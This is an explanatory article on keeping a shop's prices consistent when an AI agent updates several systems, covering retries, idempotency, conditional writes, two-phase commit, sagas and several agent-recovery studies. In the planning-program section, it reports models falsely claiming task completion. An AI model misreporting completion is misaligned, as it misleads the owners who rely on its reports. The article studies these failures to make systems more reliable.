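An agent can retry without good reason and still get the right result if the original request was lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores the decision to retry as well as the result. It counts a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat with the original key has no further effect, or if the agent has proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Reading the data back and finding no sign of the write doesn't count as proof.

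In one test, the agent had a valid key, and some versions of the prompt also showed an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model unrelated to the shop agent of that name, used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the right key every time. In a separate test without keys, Terra and GPT-5.4 were 17 to 27 percentage points less likely to retry when the prompt listed retrying as the first option.

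The test has only four software tasks, and the researchers picked the phrases themselves, so a shop can't use it to estimate how often its agent will choose the wrong key. But an agent's tool logs may well contain keys from other operations, and choosing the correct one is completely mechanical, so there is little reason to leave the choice to a model. Liu, Liu and Lu also note that the guarantee is limited in their test because the service stores a key for 24 hours and only matches requests with identical content. An agent that resumes a failed price update two days later can't rely on it.

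Zhu and colleagues tested whether a planning program could guide an agent that cannot tell whether a write took effect. The program tracks every state the outside services could be in, given what the agent has observed, and recommends a next step, such as a query, a wait or a retry. The experiment compared the agent with and without these recommendations. In both versions, the agent had the same evidence, and a filter blocked any action that could do harm in at least one possible state.

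Across 58 matched pairs of runs, agents reached a certified completion 30 times with the recommendation and 9 times without it. A completion counted as certified only if the task was finished in every state that still fitted the evidence, including after any late commits. Whenever the agent without the recommendation succeeded, its counterpart did too. Models falsely claimed completion 76 times with the recommendation and 218 times without it.

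The two models tested, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, are small enough to run on a local computer, and a current model might need the advice less. The planner also had a full list of the ways each service might behave, with possible delays, which a shop wouldn't normally have. Planning may have been unnecessary, because in a separate test without language models, the planner and two sets of fixed rules each completed 28 of 37 cases, and the rules needed about a seventieth of the computing time. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from those rules would have helped the models as much, but a shop could try it with less computing.

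### Setting a price and raising a price

Most of these studies count duplicates, but a price change can often be written so that repeating it has no further effect. If the agent sends "Set the price to $240" five times, the price is still $240, whereas sending "Add 20%" twice raises a $200 price to $240 and then to $288. The agent should therefore calculate the new price once and send that price on every attempt.

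This table shows the final till price after the first request times out and the agent retries. In the first three rows, the retry repeats the first request, but in the last row the first request is "set to $240".

| What the agent does next | First request vanished | Already took effect | Still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends "add 20%" with the original key | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Resends "add 20%" without a key | $240 | $288 | $288 |
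| Resends "set to $240" | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Sends "set to $200" to cancel the change | $200 | $200 | $240, some time later |

Shop software generally supports the safer form. Andon Market's kiosk uses Square's payment system. In an example in Square's developer documentation, a request lowers a price from $80 to $70 by giving the new amount. The request replaces the whole record, so it also has to include every other field. A late request could therefore bring back an old tax setting or product name along with the old price.

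Shopify's *Idempotent requests* says that update and delete requests are generally idempotent and don't need a key, except for some updates with side effects. The same caution applies to a price change that triggers an email to customers. Setting the price again is harmless, but the retry could also send a second email.

When a batch write fails, even the service's own client may be unable to tell how much of it took effect. In a Square forum thread, *429 "Catalog locked by prior request" on first BatchUpsertCatalogObjects request in production*, a developer asked how to tell whether a rejected batch of catalogue changes had gone through partly or fully. The reply confirmed that the client may not know, and advised resending the batch with the same idempotency key.

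### A late write in the wrong order

Idempotency makes repeats harmless, but only when nothing different happens in between. The last row of the table shows the problem. It also arises if the agent never sends the tills a second request:

| Time | Event | Web shop and marketplace | Tills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent changes the web shop and marketplace, then sends $240 to the tills | $240 | $200 |
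| 10:01 | The request to the tills times out | $240 | $200 |
| 10:02 | The agent reads the tills and decides that the change failed | $240 | $200 |
| 10:03 | The agent restores the old price elsewhere and reports that all prices are back at $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 10:05 | The late request takes effect | $200 | $240 |

After the agent restored the old price, the web shop, the marketplace, the chatbot and the shelf label show $200. The tills charge $240 because the delayed request still reached them. Every write was idempotent and none happened twice, so a benchmark that counts duplicates would find no errors. An idempotency key wouldn't have helped, because the tills had never seen the key on the $240 request and would still have carried it out. Restoring the old price is a form of compensation, a later action that reverses an earlier write. It caused the overcharge here, since the tills would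 otherwise only have been late in changing to $240.

Retrying can have the same problem. Suppose the agent resends $240 at 10:02, the tills accept it, and the owner corrects the price to $230 at 10:04. If the original request arrives at 10:05, the price goes back to $240. A key helps here because the tills have already carried out a request with that key, so they ignore the late one. A key can therefore be useful even on a price update that seems not to need one.

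LIMBO shows that strong models often trust an empty read-back while a request is still in flight, which is the mistake the agent makes at 10:02. Its 56% figure doesn't estimate how often an agent would cause this overcharge, because LIMBO didn't test the order of writes.

### Version numbers and conditional writes

To reject a late request, the receiving system needs to recognise that the request is out of date. A *version number* is a counter that the system keeps for each record and raises whenever the record changes. A *conditional write* tells the system to make a change only if a condition still holds, such as "set the price to $240 if the record is still at version 7". The system checks the condition and makes the change in a single step.

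Suppose the till record is at version 7 when the agent sends that request and gets a timeout. The agent reads the record and finds $200, version 7. The original request could still arrive late and take effect, because the version still matches. To prevent this, the agent has to change the version by writing to the record, so it sends "set the price to $200 if the record is still at version 7".

If the agent's write arrives first, the record moves to version 8 with a price of $200, and the tills reject the late $240 request because it specifies version 7. If the $240 request arrives first, the record moves to version 8 with a price of $240, and the tills reject the agent's write. The agent then knows that the increase went through and can finish the job in the other systems. In both cases the agent learns the outcome before it changes the web shop again.

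Making the retry conditional on the record's version only works if the system raises the version even when a write leaves the price unchanged, which is worth testing. A condition on the price is weaker, because "set to $240 if the price is $200" would still succeed if somebody had raised the price and put it back in the meantime.

Conditional writes also help with the stale reads described earlier. If a manager changes the price after the agent has read it, the version changes and the system refuses the agent's write. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for agents that edit shared files. When that system refuses a write, it returns the current content and a list of the changes, so the agent can plan again from the current content. If the agent were raising a price by 20%, it would calculate the increase from the manager's new price.

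Commercial support for this is patchy. Square's *Optimistic Concurrency* describes version numbers on some kinds of record and a "version mismatch" error for requests with an outdated number. If a request has no number, Square assumes the latest version, so the request would go through even if it arrived late. Google lets the sender choose the number and blocks an insertion whose number is lower than the one it already holds, according to its *REST Resource* page for product data. The agent could send a price of $240 as number 41 and a later return to $200 as number 42, and Google would refuse number 41 if it arrived after number 42. But this works only when the merchant inserts the product again in its main data source. Google doesn't support the number for updates to an existing entry or for supplemental sources, which are the obvious ways to change just a price. It also warns that a change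 may take several minutes to appear in the processed product, so reading the product back immediately doesn't reliably show whether the write took effect.

The version check has to happen at the moment of the write. In October 2025, AWS had a large outage after an automated process checked that its plan for directing network traffic was newer than the one in place, and then ran unusually slowly. By the time it applied the plan, another process had installed a newer one. AWS explains that the check was out of date by then, and the slow process overwrote the newer plan. An agent can make the same mistake if it reads the version, finds the one it expected, and then sends an unconditional write.

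Restarting an agent poses a similar risk, because the old run may resume. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with this by giving each new run a higher number. The last trusted checkpoint before the outside service refuses new actions from any earlier run, but it can't withdraw a request that has already passed through.

### Systems with neither keys nor versions

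The agent's options with an older till system depend on what else that system offers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests basing the recovery rules on each service's abilities, such as cancelling a submitted request or reporting whether it has finished. If the tills confirm that they have cancelled the $240 request, the agent can safely go back to $200. If they report that the request is still pending, the agent should wait.

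If they can do none of this, it's usually safer for the agent to resend the new price of $240 than to restore the old price of $200. When it resends $240, every request that might still be in flight carries the same price, so it doesn't matter which one arrives last. If it restores $200, a delayed $240 request could reach the tills last and overwrite it. The shop also has to stop people and other agents from changing that product's price again until the old requests can no longer arrive.

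If the agent can't go forward, for example because the tills are down for the day, it should record the outcome as unknown and hand the job to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handover list the requests already sent, their known effects, what remains uncertain and what is still to do. For the coffee machine, the agent would report that the web shop and marketplace show $240, that the tills may hold either price, and that somebody should check them again before the shop opens.

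## Making a change appear everywhere at once

Idempotency keys and version numbers protect one write to one system. Raising the coffee machine's price takes five writes, and even if all of them eventually succeed, buyers can see two prices in the meantime. Database designers solved this problem decades ago, but their solution works only if every system involved supports it. A shop that rents its tills from one company and lists its products on another company's marketplace usually has to use a weaker method.

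### Four guarantees inside one database

A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a single change. In *The Transaction Concept*, Jim Gray (1981) traced the idea to contract law, where a deal binds all of the parties or none. Textbooks now list four guarantees a transaction should have. The table applies them to a shop that keeps all five copies of its price in one database.

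| Guarantee | Meaning | For the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Either every write takes effect or none does | If the fifth write fails, the other four copies go back to $200 |
| Consistency | If the data obeyed the database's rules before the transaction, it obeys them afterwards | If a rule forbids charging more than the shown price, the database rejects a change that would leave the label at $200 and the tills at $240 |
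| Isolation | Transactions that run at the same time don't see each other's unfinished work | A checkout finds $200 in every copy or $240 in every copy |
| Durability | A committed change survives a crash | After a power cut, the price is still $240 |

Gray named only atomicity, consistency and durability as properties of a transaction, but he also required isolation, which keeps a transaction's updates hidden until it commits. He reasoned that otherwise another transaction might read an unfinished update and act on it. For example, if a checkout reads the new $240 price and completes a sale before the price change fails, undoing the price change would mean undoing the sale too, and it may be too late for that.

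Gray also set apart "real" actions, which nobody can undo, such as a cash machine paying out money. The system should postpone them until the transaction commits. An email announcing a price cut can't be undone either, so it should go out only after the tills have the lower price.

A transaction can satisfy all four guarantees and still write the mistaken $24 to every copy, unless the database has a rule that rejects such a large drop.

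### Two-phase commit

When the copies are in separate databases, each database can give these guarantees only for its own data. *Two-phase commit* makes the change atomic across all of them by adding a *coordinator*, a program that checks that every system can make the change before telling any of them to make it. Gray compared it to a wedding, where the minister pronounces the couple married only after both have said "I do".

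Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out the messages one by one. With the five systems from the coffee-machine example, and the web shop going first, they are:

| Step | Sender | Receiver | Message | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web shop | Coordinator | Prepared | 1 |
| 2 | Coordinator | The other four systems | Prepare | 4 |
| 3 | The other four systems | Coordinator | Prepared | 4 |
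| 4 | Coordinator | All five systems | Commit | 5 |

That makes 14 messages, or 3N − 1 for N systems. Before a system replies "Prepared", it checks that it can store $240 and saves the pending change where a crash won't erase it. It can abort at any point before that reply. Afterward, it still holds the old price but can no longer abort on its own. If any system aborts or takes too long to reply, the coordinator tells the rest to abort, and every system keeps $200.

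The weak point is a coordinator crash after the last "Prepared" reply, because the five systems then can't determine whether it decided to commit or abort. The tills can't move to $240, because the coordinator may have aborted the change, or go back to $200, because it may have told another system to commit before it crashed. They have to wait with the price record locked. If the till software can't read a locked price, nobody can buy the coffee machine over the counter until someone repairs the coordinator.

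Two-phase commit never lets one system commit while another aborts, but every system may have to stop and wait if the coordinator fails. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit makes this less likely by using several coordinators. With 2F + 1 coordinators, it keeps working as long as F + 1 are up, so surviving one failure takes three. Two-phase commit is the case where F is zero, with a single coordinator.

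### Why hosted software rarely offers "prepare"

Shop platforms and marketplaces generally commit a price as soon as they accept a request to set it. They rarely let an outside program prepare a price and decide later whether it should take effect. Helland (2005) explains this reluctance in *Data on the Outside versus Data on the Inside*. A participating system must hold locks until the coordinator decides whether to commit, which he calls "a serious ceding of independence". A marketplace would have to let every merchant's software lock records on its machines, and if a merchant's coordinator crashed, the listing would stay locked. The marketplace also couldn't reject a price after replying "Prepared", even if it then found that the price broke its rules.

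Pat Helland spent most of his career building transaction systems, but he came to doubt that they suit large applications. In *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* (2017), he compares a system that needs every machine to be working with an aeroplane that needs all its engines, where each extra engine makes a failure more likely. Helland was thinking of thousands of machines, and his objection is fairly weak for a shop. If each of five systems is up 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, all five are up 99.5% of the time, which is good enough for a nightly price change.

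His other objection is that applications often have to cross trust boundaries and run on different platforms under different operators. This applies just as much to a shop with five systems, because the shop cannot add a prepare step to a marketplace that someone else runs.

Gray described the same limit in 1981, using the example of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but each booking is a finished transaction with another company. If the trip falls through, the agent can't abort the bookings and has to cancel them one at a time. This idea later became the saga, a sequence of separate commits, each with its own compensating action.

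Even if all five systems offered a prepare step, a language model would be a poor coordinator. The coordinator has to save its decision and keep sending it until every system has received it, but an agent's run can end in the middle of a job. Ordinary software should do the coordinating, and the agent should supply only the product and the price.

### Fractured reads

Two-phase commit gets every system to the same decision, but not at the same instant. The "Commit" message may reach the web shop two seconds before it reaches the chatbot's price table. Anyone who reads both during those two seconds gets $240 from one and $200 from the other. This is a *fractured read*, in which a reader sees only some of a transaction's updates. *Atomic visibility* means that readers see all of them or none.

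Locks can make changes to two records appear at the same time if every reader locks both records before reading either. *Consistent Badge Count at Scale*, an engineer's explanation of the problem, describes this as too much overhead for a service with many more reads than writes, because each read takes two round trips and delays writes to the same records.

Bailis and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable Atomic Visibility with RAMP Transactions*, found a way to avoid the locks. RAMP stands for Read Atomic Multi-Partition, where a partition is a part of a database that runs on its own machine. There are three versions of the method, and all of them let the reader notice and repair a fractured read. In the version that is quickest to read from, the coffee machine's new price would go through these steps:

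1. The writer gives the transaction a timestamp, say 12. It sends $240 to the web shop and the chatbot's table, along with the timestamp and a list of the records in the transaction. Both systems store the new price next to the old one but go on showing $200.
2. When both have stored it, the writer tells each of them to make version 12 current. The web shop does so first.
3. A reader asks both systems for the current price. The web shop returns $240 with timestamp 12 and the list, which includes the chatbot's table. The chatbot's table returns $200 with timestamp 5.
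4. The reader can tell from the list that the chatbot's table must also have a version 12. It asks for that version and gets $240.

The last request always finds a stored version, because the writer makes no version current until every system has stored it. Nobody has to wait, and a writer that crashes halfway doesn't block readers. A reader who arrives before either system has switched gets the old price of $200 from both, so the result is consistent. RAMP doesn't stop two agents from overwriting each other's prices, so the stale reads described earlier remain possible.

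Fractured reads are rare but not negligible. *RAMP-TAO* (2021) found that 1 in 1,500 batched reads in TAO, the data store behind Facebook, showed a partial update. The original RAMP method was a bad fit for TAO because it adds a check to every read and needs databases that can hold several versions of a record. Facebook's variant checks only data that a transaction has changed recently.

Even the owner of an entire data store had to redesign the method to use it, so a shop is unlikely to persuade a marketplace and a till supplier to adopt it together. The method also wouldn't work for a paper shelf label, which has room for only one version. For systems that don't cooperate, the shop can use one or more of four substitutes.

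### One authoritative price at checkout

The first substitute for changing every copy at once is to rely on fewer copies. If every checkout gets the price from one pricing service, a single write changes the charged price everywhere. The displayed prices are still copies, though, and a web page that shows $200 may be out of date when a customer reads it. Helland explained in a 2005 paper that this is true of all messages. Their contents always come from the past, because the sender may have changed the data by the time anyone reads them.

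Helland recommends attaching a date or version to any data that leaves a system. In his example, the California edition of "The New York Times" for 4 January 2005 is always the same issue, while "The New York Times" alone could mean any issue. A shop could do this by storing a version number with the price on each page and sending that number back at checkout. If the page has version 7 and the pricing service has version 8, the checkout shows the new total and asks the buyer to confirm it. This applies the conditional write from the previous section to a purchase.

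The method suits a web shop better than a physical one, whose tills have to keep working when the connection drops.

Software that buys on a person's behalf needs something similar, since it may have picked the product from a feed that is hours old. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes an open standard for such purchases, created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. xpay's *ACP* dates the standard's stable version to 17 April 2026. The merchant runs the checkout interface, and every call to it returns the latest authoritative state, according to the protocol's *Checkout* page.

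Adyen, a payments company, supports the protocol and documents the steps. When a buyer's agent opens a checkout session, Adyen asks the merchant's backend to check the stock and work out the total. Updating the items or the address produces a new total, and the agent can read the session again to confirm the amount to pay. Merchants can add an optional "commit session" step, in which Adyen asks them to check the price or stock a final time before Adyen authorises the payment.

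The Universal Commerce Protocol, a competing standard, has a similar design. The January version of its *Schema Reference* (2026) requires totals in every checkout and provides messages for errors. A session expires six hours after it opens unless the merchant sets another time.

Say a buyer's agent finds the coffee machine at $200 in a product feed and opens a session, and the merchant's backend returns $240. The protocol has given the agent the correct total before it pays, but the feed is still wrong. Whether the buyer hears about the extra $40 depends on the agent. The protocols also rely on the price in the merchant's backend, so if a partial update left the old price there, the authoritative total will use the old price.

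A price change during the session is harder to handle. If the session opens with a total of $200 and a price rise adds $40 an hour later, the merchant can honour the earlier total and lose the $40, or return the new total and let the agent decide whether to accept it. A session can last six hours without guaranteeing the price for that long, so the merchant should choose a policy in advance. Without the final check, the backend may not detect the price change.

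### A common start time

A shop can also load the new price into every system in advance, with an instruction to start using it at the same moment. Gray describes a proposal by David Reed, then at MIT, for a database that never overwrites a value and instead stores the period in which each value holds. In that notation, a rise on 1 June looks like this:

coffee machine: ⟨$200, [1 March, 1 June)⟩, ⟨$240, [1 June, \*)⟩

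The asterisk means that the second period has no end yet. An ordinary database can do the same. *Versioning reference data with effective_from dates*, a developer's guide, recommends adding a row with a start date for each new price and looking up the row that applies. The old rows also let the shop show later what it charged on a given day.

Loading prices early makes timeouts much less dangerous. If the agent sends the June price on 30 May and the tills store it two hours late, no buyer is affected. The agent can read back all five systems the next day and fix any that lack the new price. Loading early works like the prepare phase of a two-phase commit, except that the systems switch to the new price at a set time instead of waiting for a "Commit" message.

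Scheduling the price in advance gives a weaker guarantee than two-phase commit, because a system can still drop the scheduled price after the agent has checked it. Cancelling the change also has to succeed in all five systems. If the owner cancels ten minutes before the start and one cancellation fails, that system alone will switch to the new price. The shop therefore needs a cancellation deadline that leaves time to check the result.

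Some copies, including the paper label and quite possibly the chatbot's table, can't store a price that takes effect later. Scheduling a job to update them at nine o'clock is less reliable than storing the price in advance, because the update can fail.

The systems' clocks may also differ. Reed's design used an artificial "pseudo-time" because keeping one clock for a whole network is difficult. Gray objected that it was unclear how pseudo-time would relate to real time for physical devices such as cash machines. If a shop's tills run three minutes fast, a price rise set for 9:00 takes effect at 8:57, and customers pay $240 for a machine labelled $200 until the labels change. A missing time zone can cause a larger error: if a New York shop enters "1 June, midnight" and the till software reads it as Greenwich time, the tills will switch at 8 p.m. on 31 May.

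### Pausing sales

The agent can pause sales of the coffee machine while it changes the price, so that nobody pays the wrong one. It marks the product as unavailable at every checkout, changes the price in all five systems, reads each price back and puts the product on sale again. This is a crude form of isolation. Buyers may still see two prices during the change, but they can't buy the machine at either.

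Pausing the checkouts also takes several writes, and one may fail. That does little harm if the agent waits until every checkout has confirmed the pause before changing any price. After the price change, a checkout that fails to resume loses sales but doesn't overcharge anyone.

If the write to the tills times out, the pause can be long, because the product has to stay off sale until the agent knows what the tills hold and that no late request can change it. A physical shop already pauses sales every night when it closes. A web shop has no closing time, so it would probably want to save this method for large changes or slow-selling products.

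### Which system to change first

The remaining substitute takes almost no extra work. The shop orders the writes so that stopping at any point leaves a harmless mismatch, meaning that no buyer pays more than the shown price.

Raising a shown price can never break this invariant, and neither can lowering a charged price. Those writes should therefore come first. For a rise, the agent changes the labels and then the tills. For a cut, it changes the tills and then the labels. Here is the result if the job stops between the two:

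| Change | First write | Shown price | Charged price | Buyer at the till |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from $200 to $240 | Labels | $240 | $200 | Pays $40 less than shown |
| Rise from $200 to $240 | Tills | $200 | $240 | Pays $40 more than shown |
| Cut from $200 to $160 | Tills | $200 | $160 | Pays $40 less than shown |
| Cut from $200 to $160 | Labels | $160 | $200 | Pays $40 more than shown |

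With the right order, if the change stops halfway, the shop collects $40 less than the label price on each machine and overcharges nobody. That $40 is a real loss only after an unfinished rise, when the shop meant to collect it. After an unfinished cut, the shop collects the $160 it had already decided to accept, but loses the customers who saw $200 on the label and walked away.

In the original coffee-machine example, the agent tried to update the tills before the chatbot's table and the paper label had changed. For a price rise, that is close to the worst order. It is better to change the label and the chatbot's table first, then the web shop and the marketplace, and the tills last. If the request to the tills then times out, they hold either $200 or $240, while every label and page already shows $240. The agent still has to find out which price the tills hold, but no customer is charged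 more than the displayed price.

This only works if the agent finishes one group before it starts the next. For a price rise, it must confirm that every label has changed before it writes to any till. For a cut, it must confirm that every till charges $160 before it lowers a label. If it can't confirm the new price on one till, the labels stay at $200 and the discount starts late.

Reversing a half-finished price rise counts as a price cut, so the tills have to go back to $200 before the labels do. The agent must also make sure that no late request can set the tills to $240 again.

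But this order makes failures harder to spot, because undercharged customers rarely complain. If the shop sells 30 machines before anyone notices, it has lost $1,200. A shop that uses this method therefore needs another way to detect that a job has stopped. Price inspectors and Google may also object, because they count mismatches in either direction. Laws that entitle a buyer to the lower of two prices are much less of a concern, since the buyer is already paying the lower one.

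### Where the order of writes fails

The method works because the invariant is an inequality. No order of writes can keep all the prices equal, since the first write makes one price differ from the rest. This matters for separate channels that each show and charge their own price. If the web shop changes first during a rise from $200 to $240, someone who saw $200 on the marketplace may find $240 in the web shop. If the marketplace changes first, the reverse happens. The invariant still holds, because buyers in each channel pay the price on the page, but the retailer is quoting two prices.

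The nightly copying job can also disrupt a carefully ordered update. If it copies an outdated master record partway through a price rise, it might reset the labels before the tills. The shop should either suspend the job during the change, or build the update order into the job and have the agent write only to the master record.

A price can also change between the time a customer sees it and the time they pay. Suppose a customer picks up the coffee machine at 9:55, when the label shows $200. Staff change the label at 9:58, the tills change at 10:00, and the customer pays $240 at 10:05. The till price was never higher than the label price at the same moment, but the customer paid $40 more than the price they had read. For a price rise, the gap between the two writes has to be longer than a buyer takes to reach the till, so a rise is best done overnight. A cut needs no gap, because a customer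 who remembers the old price expects to pay more.

Cached web pages lengthen that delay. If the web shop caches its pages for up to an hour, some visitors will see the old $200 price for up to an hour after the change. The agent often can't update the page first, because one price field controls both the page and the checkout. The checkout then changes immediately and the cached pages change later. This is the wrong order for a price rise, because customers can see a higher price at checkout than on the page.

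Staggering the start times can make up for some of this. For a price rise at 9:00, the shop can set the labels to change at 8:45 and the tills at 9:00, and reverse the order for a price cut. The 15-minute gap is enough to cover clocks that are three minutes apart. If the shop can schedule the page and the checkout separately, it can leave a longer gap between them to allow for the cache.

However long the gap is, a buyer may still see the old price in a browser tab left open since last week, or in an old email that offers the machine at $200. The checkout can show the current total and ask the buyer to agree to it. An emailed offer needs an expiry date, because without one somebody at the shop will have to decide whether to honour it.

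## Undoing a half-finished change

A careful order of writes limits the harm when a price change stops partway, but the shop still has to either finish the change in every system or restore the old price wherever the new one has arrived. Restoring the old price takes more than a simple undo, because each finished write has already committed and buyers may have acted on the new price.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long database transactions that keep shorter ones waiting. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of short transactions that each commit separately, so other work can run in between. Each step has its own compensation, and the database guarantees that either every step completes or compensations run to make up for the steps that had completed.

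Chang and Geng write the steps as T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations as C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the compensations for the earlier steps run in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ down to C₁. Suppose an agent raises the coffee machine's price in the order chatbot's table, web shop, marketplace, master record, tills, and the marketplace refuses the change:

| Step | Write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Chatbot's table to $240 | Commits |
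| T₂ | Web shop to $240 | Commits |
| T₃ | Marketplace to $240 | Refused |
| C₂ | Web shop to $200 | Commits |
| C₁ | Chatbot's table to $200 | Commits |

The saga never reaches the master record or the tills, so all five systems end at $200. It doesn't need C₃ because the marketplace refused the write, which left nothing to reverse. If the marketplace had timed out instead, the agent would first have to rule out a late commit.

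Undoing the steps in reverse order works well for prices. If a price rise changed the labels before the tills, the saga restores the tills first, so no buyer pays more than the shown price during the undo either.

Sagas make lasting partial updates much rarer, provided the compensations work. Take the earlier run of 2,000 products, with five writes each and an independent 1% chance that any write fails. About 98 products hit a failure. A product stays half-changed only if one of its compensations fails as well, which has a probability of

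Σ (k = 1 to 5) 0.99^(k−1) × 0.01 × (1 − 0.99^(k−1)) ≈ 0.00096,

where k is the step that fails. That comes to about 2 products. The other 96 hold $200 everywhere, so their prices agree, but they have missed the increase. If the failures are temporary, retrying each failed write once would do better, leaving only about one product in the run incomplete.

### Going back or going on

A retry works only if the cause of the failure can go away. When the underlying infrastructure has failed, AWS recommends *forward recovery*, in which the saga retries the step and continues. If the marketplace rejects the $240 price for breaking one of its rules, a retry will fail too, and the agent has to undo the changes it has already made or ask the owner.

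The software also has to be able to undo a half-finished change. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* divides the steps of a saga into three kinds. *Compensable* steps come first, and a later action can reverse them. The *pivot* is the point of no return. *Retryable* steps follow, and the software repeats them until they succeed.

If the owner cuts the price from $200 to $160 and wants to email customers about it, the email is the pivot, because nobody can unsend it. The agent should first set the tills, the web shop and the marketplace to $160, since customers will try to pay that price there. If one of these updates fails, the agent can still restore $200 in the others. Once the email has gone out, the agent can no longer undo the change and has to finish it. The chatbot's table can wait until then, because the agent can safely repeat that write if it fails.

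Microsoft advises putting irreversible steps after all the critical checks, which here means reading back the price at every checkout before sending the email.

### Reserving before committing

*Try-confirm-cancel* avoids many compensations by splitting each write into two steps. In the "try" step, every system stores the $240 price as a reservation that buyers can't see. If all five systems accept, the coordinating software confirms the reservations and the price goes live. If any system rejects the write, the software cancels the reservations.

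Reserving a change before confirming it resembles two-phase commit, but the reservation is an ordinary record, like a seat an airline holds for a customer. The database therefore doesn't have to stay locked while the software decides whether to confirm. A confirmation can still arrive late or fail. The software then has to keep sending it until it succeeds, and buyers may see two prices in the meantime.

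The main obstacle is that each system must offer all three operations. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) estimate that this method takes about 50 lines of code per tool and observe that ordinary web interfaces and mail servers don't support it. A shop whose systems accept scheduled prices can get much of the same benefit by loading the new price early and cancelling it if any system rejects it.

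### What a compensation leaves behind

A compensation is another write, and it can fail. A system that accepted a change sometimes rejects its reverse. For example, the rule that stops a price from rising more than 10% in a day allows a cut from $200 to $160, but undoing that cut is a 25% rise, so the rule would hold the price at $176. The saga would then have added a third price to the two it was supposed to reconcile.

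A compensation can also erase somebody else's work. Suppose the agent raises the web shop's price from $200 to $240 at 10:00, a manager changes it to $230 at 10:02, and the marketplace rejects $240 at 10:03. If the agent now restores $200, the manager's price is lost. Microsoft calls this a lost update and suggests rereading the value before changing it. A conditional write is safer. The agent sends the web shop a request to restore $200 only if the record still has the version number from the agent's write. If the web shop rejects the request, the agent should leave the manager's price alone and report the conflict.

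Microsoft also suggests using updates that give the same result in any order, such as "add $40" and "subtract $40". This works for stock counts and account balances. It doesn't work for the coffee machine's price, because subtracting $40 from the manager's $230 gives $190, which nobody chose.

Sales are harder to reverse than prices. If the web shop sells three machines at $240 before the agent restores $200, the compensation changes the price field but not the three orders. arc42, a project that publishes guidance on software architecture, notes that "already-observed intermediate states remain". Those buyers paid the price on the page, so the shop hasn't broken its rule about overcharging, but they may notice that the machine cost $40 less a few minutes later. Refunding the difference would cost $120, and the saga doesn't cover the business decision of whether to do so. After a failed price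 cut, the shop can hardly ask people who paid $160 for another $40. The software should at least list the orders placed while the wrong price was showing and pass them to a person.

Another agent may also have read the temporary price. Suppose an agent preparing a 10% weekend discount reads $240 and posts $216 just before the first agent restores the price to $200. The discounted price is now $16 higher than the normal price. Microsoft suggests a *semantic lock*, a flag on the record that marks an update in progress. This helps only if every program and person who uses the price checks the flag.

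### Letting language models choose

In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes each compensation in advance. An agent chooses its steps during the run, so either a programmer must write a compensation for every step it might take, or something has to work out the compensations later. Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, uses language models for much of this work.

In its main example, SagaLLM books a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne in five steps: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. The compensation for each booking is to cancel it. The system stores the details of the trip, a log of what it has done and why, and a graph of which steps depend on which. If a booking fails, the system uses the graph to find the other bookings it must cancel, then replans that part of the trip. Separate validation agents check the plans. Chang and Geng keep these agents' input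 very short so that the agents are less likely to lose track of a constraint.

Their evidence, from March 2025, consists of individual planning problems and includes no success rates. In one, Pat has to drive friends from the airport to a wedding, and an accident triples the travel times at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leaving for the airport at 1:05, although he had arrived there at 12:40. An agent that made the same mistake with prices might forget that the web shop already had the $240 price and never change it back, which is a good reason to keep the log outside the model. The results are weaker evidence for SagaLLM as a whole. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but GPT-o1 also got everyone to the wedding on time, with a more cautious plan.

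Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that SagaLLM relies on prompts for the parts that most need to be right. A language model writes the code that carries out the plan, picks the compensation for each step and fills in the compensation's details. An error in any of these could leave a booking in place or cancel the wrong one.

RAC moves the recovery into ordinary software, which logs every tool call before it runs and again when it finishes or fails. After a failure, the software retries if the error looks temporary, and otherwise uses a model to suggest an alternative tool. If that fails too, it reads the log backwards and runs a compensating action for every completed step. It then summarizes the recovery in the agent's text, so the agent can continue without working out the recovery itself.

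The software first looks up each compensation in the developer's settings. If it finds nothing there, it checks the tool's description, where RAC adds a field for naming the reverse action, such as "cancel_flight" for "book_flight". It asks a language model only if neither source names one.

Perera and colleagues tested the system on customer-service and planning tasks, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the retail part of the customer-service test, RAC succeeded 100% of the time, SagaLLM 98% and a plain agent 90%, where handing the customer to a person could also count as success. The gaps were wider on three planning tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention:

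| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the closest to a half-finished price change, because the agent must cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. When Perera and colleagues repeated this task with GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three times. But the plain agent with GPT-5.4 succeeded every time on the permanent breakdowns. Three runs per task are too few to establish much.

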